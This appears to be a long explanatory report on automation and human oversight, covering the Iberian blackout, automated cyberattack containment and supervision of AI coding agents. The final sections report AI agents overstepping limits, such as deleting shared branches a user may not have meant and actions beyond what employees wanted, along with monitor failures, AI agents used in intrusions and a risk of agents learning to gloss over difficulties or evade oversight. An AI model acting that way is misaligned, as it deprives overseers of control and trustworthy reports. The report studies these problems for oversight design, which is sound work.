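The operators damped the oscillations by following a preset procedure agreed between France and Spain, but their actions contributed to another problem by raising the voltage. Reconnecting lines spread the same power over more of them, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

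Shunt reactors can bring the voltage down. Spain switched them by hand, and at 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had switched off some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. When the voltage began its final rise, they had less than a minute before the first large disconnection. ENTSO-E's expert panel found that they could not reconnect the reactors in time, and it recommended automatic switching. Because a person had to switch the reactors, the grid lacked a defence that a simple preset limit could have provided.

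Other defences were automatic but badly designed for the event. Reactors and generators lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would therefore absorb only 10 after cutting its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less than the rules required.

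Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV in some circumstances. Some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV and others up to 440 kV, so some could disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded the permitted maximum. A limit of 420 kV, as in Portugal, would have left a margin of 15 or 20 kV. Some plants disconnected earlier than the Spanish rules allowed because their owners had set the voltage thresholds too low or left out the delay that lets a short spike pass.

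Load shedding then worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. It responds to falling frequency, but the underlying problem was high voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that disconnecting customers reduced the flow on the lines and removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. The expert panel's simulations also suggest that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid. In the formula above, extra inertia slows the fall in frequency but does not correct a voltage setting.

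Load shedding can worsen a power shortage. If a district uses 10 MW and its rooftops generate 12 MW, it supplies 2 MW to the grid. A relay that disconnects the district to reduce demand takes those 2 MW away. The original rule made sense when customers only consumed electricity, but the panel recommended blocking disconnection when power is flowing out of a district.

Who was at fault remains in dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called for a review of generators' overvoltage settings and for providers of voltage control to meet their obligations. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, emphasized the operator's more than one hundred manual switching actions that morning. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, but the independent findings support part of each account. In April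 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against the grid operator and several power companies, according to Bialek.

### How engineers coordinate and revise settings

Two relays often detect the same fault, so engineers must decide which trips first. The one nearest the fault might trip after 0.1 seconds, and a backup further away after 0.4 seconds if the fault is still there. If the backup trips too soon, it cuts off a larger area unnecessarily, but if it trips too late, equipment may burn. Engineers choose these delays by simulating faults at many points on the network, then test the relays by feeding them artificial signals.

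A new power station or data centre can change the currents and voltages that those delays depend on, so the study needs repeating. The simulation also has to include the settings other owners have chosen. South Australia's simulation did not include the wind turbines' counters, so it would have predicted that the turbines stayed connected, however carefully AEMO had run it.

ENTSO-E's experts want grid operators to check generators' protection settings against the system's needs and to investigate unexpected disconnections in normal operation before they contribute to a blackout. They also recommend joint drills and a standard way to share data after an event. Investigators could not obtain all the records they needed this time, as an engineer told Science Media Centre Spain, and the causes of some disconnections are still unknown.

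Spain's delay in changing its voltage rules for renewable plants before the 2025 blackout seems to have been due more to the approval process than to any technical difficulty. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica had already identified the weakness in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Spain changed its voltage-control procedure on 12 June 2025, only 45 days after the collapse, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* (2025).

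Lessons from a grid failure in one country may also come too late to prevent one in another. The expert panel noted that the causes in Iberia resembled those of a 2024 blackout in south-eastern Europe, and it amended two recommendations from the inquiry into that blackout. Three weeks after the Iberian collapse, North Macedonia's grid also failed following excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) investigates that failure.

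### What AI may do in the control room

Grid companies in 2026 use AI mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, to spot unusual readings and to suggest actions. No general ban stops them from using it for more, but North American standards make certified human operators responsible for real-time decisions, whatever advisory software they use. The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply as high-risk, so Article 14's requirement for human oversight will cover it once those provisions apply.

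Faster advice could be useful even if a person still makes the decision. EPRI notes that the programs operators use to simulate a line failure typically rerun every five or ten minutes, or on request, and that rapid switching can outpace them. An operator who reconnects three lines in four minutes may be relying on a forecast that includes none of them. An AI model that estimated the effect on voltage in a second or two could warn the operator before each switch. But it might be least reliable during a cascade of excessive voltage, when the operator would most need it, if its training data contained no such cascade.

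The case for using AI in the fastest layers of grid control is weaker. A relay that compares a measurement with a threshold is already fast enough, and engineers can test it thoroughly. The failures in Australia, Virginia and Spain came largely from thresholds that were wrong or that other people didn't know about. None of the recommendations that Power Magazine lists involves AI, and several are for simple automatic controls and better checks on existing ones. AI could help engineers search thousands of settings for conflicts, and the engineers would have days to review what it finds.

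### Are the rules keeping pace?

The record so far is discouraging, though inquiries into blackouts, like those into shoot-downs, leave out the times when everything worked. The loss in Virginia was larger in 2026 than in 2024, but that doesn't by itself prove that settings got worse, because the number of data centres also grew. If two and a half times as much demand was exposed to the fault in 2026, the same share disconnected as in 2024, which would still mean that two years of warnings had achieved very little.

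Delay matters more when new equipment spreads quickly. If the capacity with a bad setting doubles every two years and a new rule takes four years, four times as much capacity will have the setting by the time the rule arrives. Correcting existing sites then takes more time. For each problem, regulators could publish the date someone first reported it, the date of the new rule and the date by which owners had changed 90% of the affected equipment.

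Ordinary faults offer a better test than blackouts because they happen more often. Before each year, a grid operator could record how much generation and demand its model expects to disconnect after each common type of fault. If the model predicts 200 MW for a fault and 800 MW disconnects, the extra 600 MW points to settings the operator doesn't know about, even if no customer noticed anything.

The most informative comparison would be between the model's errors for old and new equipment. If the model predicts the behaviour of ten-year-old power stations well but is repeatedly wrong about sites connected in the past year, the rules are falling behind. If the errors are equally small for both, and stay small as new kinds of equipment connect, engineers are probably keeping up. To make this comparison, operators would need recordings from inside wind farms, data centres and large groups of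 rooftop panels, including from owners who currently have no duty to provide them.

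## Should a person approve the containment of a cyberattack?

Security staff can contain a cyberattack much as engineers contain a fault on a power grid, by disconnecting the affected part. Unlike lightning, though, an intruder looks for another way in after being cut off. Staff often can't tell at first whether they are seeing an intruder or a colleague doing something unusual. Disconnecting the wrong computer stops people from working, but waiting for a manager's approval may give a real intruder time to spread.

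### From one computer to the rest

An intruder rarely begins on the computer that holds what they want. They might enter a receptionist's laptop through a software flaw, or phone the help desk and pretend to be the receptionist. They then collect passwords or log-in keys, use them to reach other machines, and finally steal or encrypt data. The defence has four steps:

1. Alert: software notices something odd, such as a laptop trying to log in to 40 servers.
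2. Triage: an analyst or a program works out whether the alert is real and how serious it is.
3. Decision: someone chooses a response and, if the rules require it, gets approval.
4. Containment: staff or software cut off whatever the intruder is using.

Approval lengthens only the third step, so removing it saves little if the alert has already waited hours for an analyst.

The main containment actions differ in how many people they affect and how easily staff can undo them.

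| Action | What it cuts off | Who suffers if the alarm is false | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a device | Nearly all its network connections | One person if it is a laptop, many if it is a server | Release it from the security console |
| Disabling an account | New log-ins with that account | One person, or every program that uses the account | Restore the account and restart any programs that failed |
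| Blocking traffic | Connections to or from an address | Anyone who shares the address or needs the service behind it | Remove the block and resend what was lost |
| Shutting down a service | Everything the service does | All its users | Restart it, which can take hours if staff have to check the data |

Disabling an account may also not be enough to remove an intruder. *M-Trends 2026*, a report from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, says that attackers collect session cookies and long-lived tokens, which show a service that someone has already logged in (Kutscher, 2026). The intruder may stay connected unless staff cancel those too.

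### How fast attackers spread

Most published timings come from companies that sell defences. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move to another system after first gaining access. ReliaQuest (2026) measures it in its own customers' incidents. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents, and Mandiant's figures come from over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

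| What the company timed | Result for 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal's move to a second system | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| An intruder's move to a second system | 34 minutes on average, 4 minutes at the fastest | ReliaQuest |
| From first access to data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest cases | Palo Alto Networks |
| From first access to handing it to another group | 22 seconds (median) | Kutscher |

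The two averages are close, which is some reason to trust them. But an intruder stopped on the first machine has no breakout time, so the averages leave out those intrusions and don't show how many intrusions allow enough time for a human decision. Breakout time is also measured from the break-in, so if the alert comes ten minutes later, an intruder who takes 29 minutes leaves the defenders 19. The fastest recorded times deserve less weight, since a company that investigates more incidents will tend to find a faster one even if attackers haven't changed.

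The median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds largely because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the groups don't have to negotiate a sale in that time. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

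Many intruders are also in no hurry. In Mandiant's cases, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. In cases of espionage or of North Koreans posing as IT workers, the median was 122 days. In 48% of the investigations, someone other than the victim found the first evidence. Faster approval would have done little for an organisation that didn't know it had an intruder.

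### How fast defenders respond

ReliaQuest, which sells security automation, says that organisations with AI and automation can contain a threat in four minutes, compared with 16 hours by hand. Its announcement gives 16 hours both as an average and as an upper limit. A year earlier, the company gave figures of three minutes and 6.3 hours, so the gap widened because the manual figure got worse. Customers may also automate the simple cases and leave the difficult ones to people, which would make the comparison exaggerate the benefit of automation.

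In September 2026 intruders used two previously unknown flaws to enter the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit that reports security flaws, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. According to the Russian article *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more hours to contain the attack. Detection took about 1% of the total. The figures don't show how much of the remaining time was spent investigating and how much, if any, was spent waiting for permission.

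### What changed when AI ran the attack

In one Argentine healthcare organisation, an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes from the server that checks log-ins. Hashes are scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) takes these details from a CrowdStrike report of 21 October on four attackers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attacker in the Argentine case compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations, using one agent to choose tasks and another to carry them out.

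*Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports a CrowdStrike estimate that such agents can run about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typically enters a few dozen. At that rate, an agent could run 50 commands in the two minutes a manager might take to approve a block. By then the intruder may have moved on to something the block doesn't cover. To keep up, a manager would have to approve a set of actions for the whole incident, such as isolating any laptop the intruder reaches.

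CrowdStrike found these campaigns because the attackers had left their agents' files in public directories, so its sample may consist of careless attackers. Kutscher also wrote that Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. CrowdStrike has since counted three times as many intrusions involving AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, though part of the increase may come from CrowdStrike looking harder.

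An older target for defenders, the 1-10-60 rule, allows one minute to detect a threat, ten to investigate it and 60 to deal with it. If a team took the full 60 minutes, an intruder with the average breakout time would have broken out half an hour earlier. CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure. One replacement that Columbus discusses is to time each stage of the defence separately, which would at least show how long people spend on approval.

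### When to act without asking

The earlier rule for when to stop a machine also works for containment. If p is the probability of a real attack, D the damage averted by not waiting, and C the cost of containing something harmless, acting at once is better on average when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an alert has a 30% chance of being real.

| | Isolating a laptop | Shutting down a core server |
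|---|---|---|
| Damage averted by not waiting (D) | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost if the alarm is false (C) | $200 | $200,000 |
| Expected benefit of acting at once | 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000 | 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000 |
| Expected cost of acting at once | 0.7 × $200 = $140 | 0.7 × $200,000 = $140,000 |
| Probability at which the two are equal | 0.4% | 50% |

Software should isolate the laptop automatically, even if 99 alerts in 100 are false. The server shutdown should require a person's approval unless the alert is more likely to be real than false.

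D is smaller than the total damage of an attack, because a person who approves containment later may still prevent most of the damage. Suppose a breach through the server would cost $500,000 and the wait gives the intruder a 40% chance of completing it. D is then $200,000, as in the table. If faster attacks raised that chance above 93%, the company would do better to shut the server down at once. If an analyst on night duty could answer quickly enough to keep the chance at 5%, D would be only $25,000 and the company should clearly wait. A company can therefore respond to faster attacks either by speeding up human approval or by removing it.

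The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every false alarm. If a tired reviewer catches only 40% of them, waiting saves 0.4 × $140,000 = $56,000 but costs $60,000, so the approval step for the server loses $4,000 even before counting real attacks that the reviewer dismisses. Mitchell and colleagues found this weakness, called approval fatigue, in prompts from AI agents.

### Three tiers of authority

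Nobody can do this sum during an attack, so organisations do it beforehand and sort containment actions into tiers. These are pre-authorised responses, except in the top tier. A typical scheme might look like this:

| Tier | Example | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Isolate an ordinary laptop, or block a known malicious address for an hour | Read about it afterwards |
| Automatic with rollback | Suspend an employee's account | Confirm or undo it within 15 minutes |
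| Approval required | Shut down the payment system | Decide before anything happens |

Being able to reverse a mistake quickly can justify automating an action that would otherwise need approval. Suppose a wrongly suspended account costs $50 a minute. The mistake costs $24,000 if nobody reviews it for eight hours, but at most $750 if an analyst restores the account within 15 minutes. If suspending the account without waiting for approval would avert $20,000 of damage from a real attack, automatic suspension is worthwhile above a 55% probability of attack with the eight-hour delay, and above 4% with the 15-minute limit. However, the company has to pay an analyst to work overnight to meet that limit at all hours.

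While a manager decides whether to shut down a server, software can take a smaller step, such as blocking the server's internet connections so that an intruder can't send data out.

Microsoft's Defender, a widely sold security product, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, it can block a suspicious device's communications and suspend an account that an attacker appears to control. Appel, who writes a blog for Defender users, notes that the feature is on by default and can contain devices that Defender doesn't manage. It acts without asking for approval and then marks the incident on the screen, which puts it at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Staff can release a device or account by clicking on it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

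Customers can also exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens the protection. That advice is sound for an ordinary laptop but less so for the core server above. As a compromise, Microsoft has since offered a narrower form of containment for critical network assets, described in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*.

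### The US Army's position

US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, has been building AI agents since April 2026. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said on 12 October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may go on to do a task unsupervised.

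It is unclear whether Eubank meant that a person approves each act. He also said that every team of agents checks in with a human team daily, but an agent can do a great deal between checks. If nobody approves its acts in that time, the human team is on the loop at most. Eubank said that the Army had not yet decided what it would permit for containment. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes him as asking, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

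The Army's Project Griffin is a pilot programme for a system that would isolate computers and block traffic by itself on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. In October, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for work worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

The Army's requirements resemble the tiers above. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that administrators must be able to adjust how confident the system has to be before each level of response, undo its commands, and stop pending actions at the higher tiers within seconds. Because administrators can stop only pending actions, the usefulness of this control depends on how long the system pauses before acting. With the illustrative response times used earlier (a median of 8 seconds),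 only about 22% of vetoes would arrive within a five-second pause.

Setting the confidence level also requires knowing how often alerts are right. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that the Army's existing monitoring system detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%. Suppose the system examines 10,000 unusual events, ten of which are attacks, and detects nine of the attacks. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events, it raises about 100 false alarms, and an alert has an 8% chance of being real. That chance is more than enough to justify isolating the laptop, but far too low to justify shutting down the server.

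### Attackers can provoke containment

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a manager's user name can lock the manager out by repeatedly entering the wrong password. Attackers can exploit automatic containment in a similar way and cause more disruption. Someone who controls one barcode scanner in a warehouse could make it imitate an infection spreading to all the others. If the software isolates every scanner on the busiest day of the year, the attacker has closed the warehouse without breaking into the rest of its systems.

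The formula above treats containment as right whenever the attack is real, so it does not cover this case, where the attack is real but containment does most of the harm. The attacker can also choose the moment when a false alarm would do the most harm, so an estimate of C from last year's records will be too low. A human approver would see the same misleading alerts, but could phone the warehouse and ask whether the scanners were behaving oddly.

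Defenders can reduce what attackers gain by provoking automatic containment. They can require evidence from a second source that the attacker is unlikely to control, let blocks expire after an hour, and exempt the most valuable machines. Each measure has a drawback. For example, an intruder who discovers which machines are exempt can hide on them, which supports Microsoft's advice against exemptions.

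An intruder might also take over the defending software. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that if adversaries attack the Army's agents, "now we're exposed". If the program has authority to suspend every account, an intruder could use it to lock out the whole organisation. Requiring a person's approval prevents this only if a separate system enforces the requirement. Denying the program permission to carry out the largest actions would be safer.

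### Fast defences can spread their own errors

In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others could no longer start properly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

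The CrowdStrike outage is only an analogy for automatic containment. People released the update in the ordinary course of business, and it crashed the machines because of a programming error. The software had not detected an attack or isolated anything, so a rule that someone must approve each containment would have made no difference. A closer equivalent would be a faulty detection rule that flagged a common program as malware and isolated every computer that ran it.

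The incident does show that one mistake in a defence shared by many computers can spread widely, and that withdrawing the mistake may not undo its effects. A company that relies on rollback should therefore test whether staff can release a thousand isolated laptops at once, including when their own laptops are among them.

Limiting the number of automatic isolations would reduce the damage from a faulty rule. Suppose a rule wrongly matches all 5,000 of a company's laptops. Isolating them at $200 each would cost $1 million, and probably more, because employees couldn't borrow a colleague's laptop. If the software could isolate only 20 laptops every ten minutes without approval, and an analyst stopped it after half an hour, it would have isolated 60 at a cost of $12,000. The same limit would let malware spread if it were infecting hundreds of laptops a minute, so the software should alert someone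 with the authority to raise the limit when it is reached.

### Trials to decide which actions need approval

As with a new preset limit, a company could start by recording for several months what the software would have contained and when, while staff decide as usual. Investigators would later establish which alerts were real. For each type of action, the company would then know:

- how often the alerts were real (p)
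- what intruders did between the software's recommendation and the human decision (D)
- what a wrongful containment would have interrupted (C)
- how many false alarms the staff caught, and how many real attacks they dismissed.

Actions far above or below the break-even point need no further study. For those near it, such as suspending an employee's account, several companies could randomly assign alerts to immediate suspension or human approval. If 10% of real intruders spread when staff had to approve the suspension and 5% spread when the software acted at once, the trial would need roughly 440 real attacks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 30% of alerts were real, the trial would need about 3,000 alerts in total.

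A company could test the decision to shut down its payment system on a copy, since it should not randomise shutdowns of the real one. Hired attackers would sometimes try to steal data and sometimes try to provoke a needless shutdown. The organisers would know the aim of each attack, and could compare the software's decisions with those of analysts who had one minute, ten minutes or an hour to decide.

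Vendors already hold some of the necessary data. Microsoft's software keeps a history of its automatic actions and lets staff undo them from there. But Microsoft explains that staff also use "Undo" to release a device after dealing with a real attack, so counting its uses would overstate the number of mistakes. If the software prompted staff to record whether the alarm had been false, independent researchers could calculate an error rate for each kind of containment.

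## Do people supervising AI agents keep a real veto?

The US Army is still deciding when its AI agents may act without approval, but many programmers already let theirs do so every day. A coding agent can delete files, install software and send data to other computers while the person responsible for it is doing something else. That person can object at several points, with different amounts of time and information at each.

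### Between two messages

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent's language model chooses an action, such as opening a file. The software around the model checks its permission rules, carries out the action and returns the result. The model then chooses the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes, asks a question or reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

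*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it while it works, and reviewing the result. Many agents also show permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a single action.

| Where a person can intervene | What the person can still change | Mode of supervision |
|---|---|---|
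| Approving a plan | The goal and the approach, but rarely each command | In the loop for the plan only |
| Answering a permission prompt | The action in the prompt | In the loop for that action |
| Watching and interrupting | Anything the agent hasn't done yet | On the loop |
| Reviewing and undoing the work | Effects that are still reversible | Out of the loop while the agent ran |

It is hard to watch an agent closely enough to veto its actions in time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median run between a user's message and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds. If an agent takes ten actions in that time, its supervisor has an average of 4.5 seconds to veto each one. With the illustrative response times used earlier (a median of 8 seconds), only about 17% of vetoes would arrive before the next action, and a programmer who has stepped away can't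 veto anything.

Users keep a lot of control over the direction of the work. In the 400,000 sessions, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Much of the danger comes from decisions about how to do the work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

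### What an acceptance rate can't show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to the same article. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

Neither figure proves that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer who rejects only the other three will have the same acceptance rate as someone who rejects three at random. The figures also leave out the prompts that users have switched off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If users mostly silenced the prompts for safe commands, the remaining prompts covered riskier commands, which makes a 97% acceptance rate more worrying. The people still answering prompts may also have been more careful than average,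 if the least careful users silenced everything.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they are willing to object. But a programmer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, a reason that rarely applies to a request to run a test.

A better way to measure attention is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

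The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. Testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. And Anthropic sells the monitor that did so well. On his programming blog, Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts tire people out, but noted that the monitor still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Even so, if people caught three times as many bad commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

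A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These developers may think they are supervising the agent well, but a command that reads a password file can do harm without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, perhaps because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and also face more prompts. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

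Careful reading doesn't always help, because the prompt may not contain what the reader needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a problem that agents add to the familiar weaknesses of security warnings. For example, an agent might ask to copy a customer list into a working folder and, 20 minutes later, ask to upload the folder. Each request looks ordinary, so the reader has to remember the first to see why the second is dangerous.

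Reviewing the work afterwards has a similar weakness, because being able to undo an agent's work is of little use to someone who thinks nothing is wrong with it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes had a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt highly confident.

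### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. A person using an agent has to do their own work while judging the agent's plan, its commands and their possible consequences. The agent produces plans and commands faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also lose the skill to recognise mistakes as they do less of the work themselves, which Bainbridge warned could happen to plant operators.

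Their argument goes further than hers. Developers often train language models on people's reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could teach agents to write confident summaries and gloss over difficulties, which would make later mistakes harder to notice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also lists the risk that training leads an agent to evade oversight.

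The evidence is much stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve prompts without much thought | Direct, from the planted commands and the developer survey |
| Attention falls during a long session | Some, from the planted commands, though the fastest clickers may explain part of it |
| Long use of agents erodes the skills that supervision needs | Indirect, mainly from studies of other AI tools and automation, and from users' own accounts |
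| Careless approvals make later agents harder to supervise | None yet for the whole cycle, which Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" feedback loop |

They propose six groups of remedies:

- asking people to think at important moments, for example by writing down their own view before they see the agent's
- asking for fewer decisions, such as one review of a finished batch of changes
- checking the supervisors, by planting known errors or measuring whether they spend less and less time on each review
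- training people and having them regularly do the task without AI
- scheduling breaks and rotating people between jobs
- choosing supervisors who have the right expertise and do not benefit from approving the work.

Breaks and planted errors have the advantage of not depending on people to notice that they are tired. The last remedy suits a bank better than a programmer working alone, who is both the user and the supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that checking supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure instead of reviewing better. A programmer who knows that the company tracks review times could wait ten seconds before clicking "approve". Users may also dislike tools that make them stop and think.

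Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent needs a person to keep track of a long series of acts as they happen. This is their reply to critics who might say that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines.

### From approving steps to interrupting them

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy offers some evidence that people adapt their supervision as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

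On this view, experienced users have moved from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision. They let harmless steps proceed without approval so that they can focus on the moments when the agent goes wrong. Anthropic concluded that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require approval of every action.

The figures don't measure whether interruptions come in time or stop anything harmful. The Decoder observed that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones, and don't interrupt 91% of runs. They may even interrupt less often per action. In the 400,000 sessions, users the company rated as novices at their task set off about five actions per message, and experts about 12. If experience with Claude Code has a similar effect, new users, who interrupt 5% of runs, do so about once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%,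 about once per 133.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the interruptions into categories, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations to check the categories. Users who reached 750 sessions within a few months were unusually keen, so they may have supervised differently from the start.

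Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These questions give the user time to think, but the agent asks only when it recognises that it is unsure, so it won't ask if it has confidently misunderstood an instruction such as "clean up old branches".

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to intervene, including through the stop function described earlier. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each act, so on-the-loop supervision can satisfy it.

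The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes. Even then, they will not cover many agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, but a typical coding agent faces only the Act's transparency rules. Article 14 would therefore not apply to such an agent, even if it could delete a company's database. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft.

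The powers to stop a system and reverse its output are least useful when an agent does something irreversible, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. If nobody can stop or reverse an act once it has begun, a person can exercise the oversight Article 14 describes only before the act, which is the legal argument for requiring confirmation first.

Asking people to confirm only irreversible actions might take little of their time. Anthropic classed 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents as irreversible, or one in 125. If an agent took ten actions per message, a user would see about one confirmation prompt for every 12 messages they sent. But Claude made these classifications, and a live system would have to recognise irreversible actions before carrying them out.

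*Regulating AI Agents* finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. Running many agents at once also makes it harder to stop them in time or undo what they have done. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which acts every five seconds. If a supervisor takes eight seconds to stop them all, they will take 160 more actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, one or two of those 160 will be. The supervisor may be able to undo the rest, but only after working out which agents have already used one another's results. The company could reduce this risk by denying most of the agents permission to do anything irreversible.

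### Who controls the monitor?

If people can't review every action, a second AI model can select which ones they see. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two such monitors for the same coding agent. One sends the user five actions to approve, and the other sends hundreds. By the 300th harmless request, the user is probably clicking "approve" by habit, so a malicious action late in the series gets through. A user with only five requests reads each one. These results come from a model of human attention, not an experiment on people.

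A monitor achieves little if the user doesn't read the prompts it selects. Suppose a monitor flags 89% of dangerous actions but leaves each decision to a user who rejects only 17% of them, the rate for Anthropic's testers early in a session. Together they stop about 15%, whereas the monitor alone would stop 89% if it blocked the actions itself. The testers would also have added little as a second check, since they rejected only six of the dangerous commands that the monitor allowed. That would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

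Claude Code's "auto mode" relies mainly on automatic blocking. Simple rules allow edits within the project, which users can usually undo, and actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. A monitor checks the remaining actions against the user's own messages and a list of forbidden acts. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. A person has to decide only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend it to most of its Claude apps.

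In real use, the monitor may perform worse than it did on the planted commands. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the monitor missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes.

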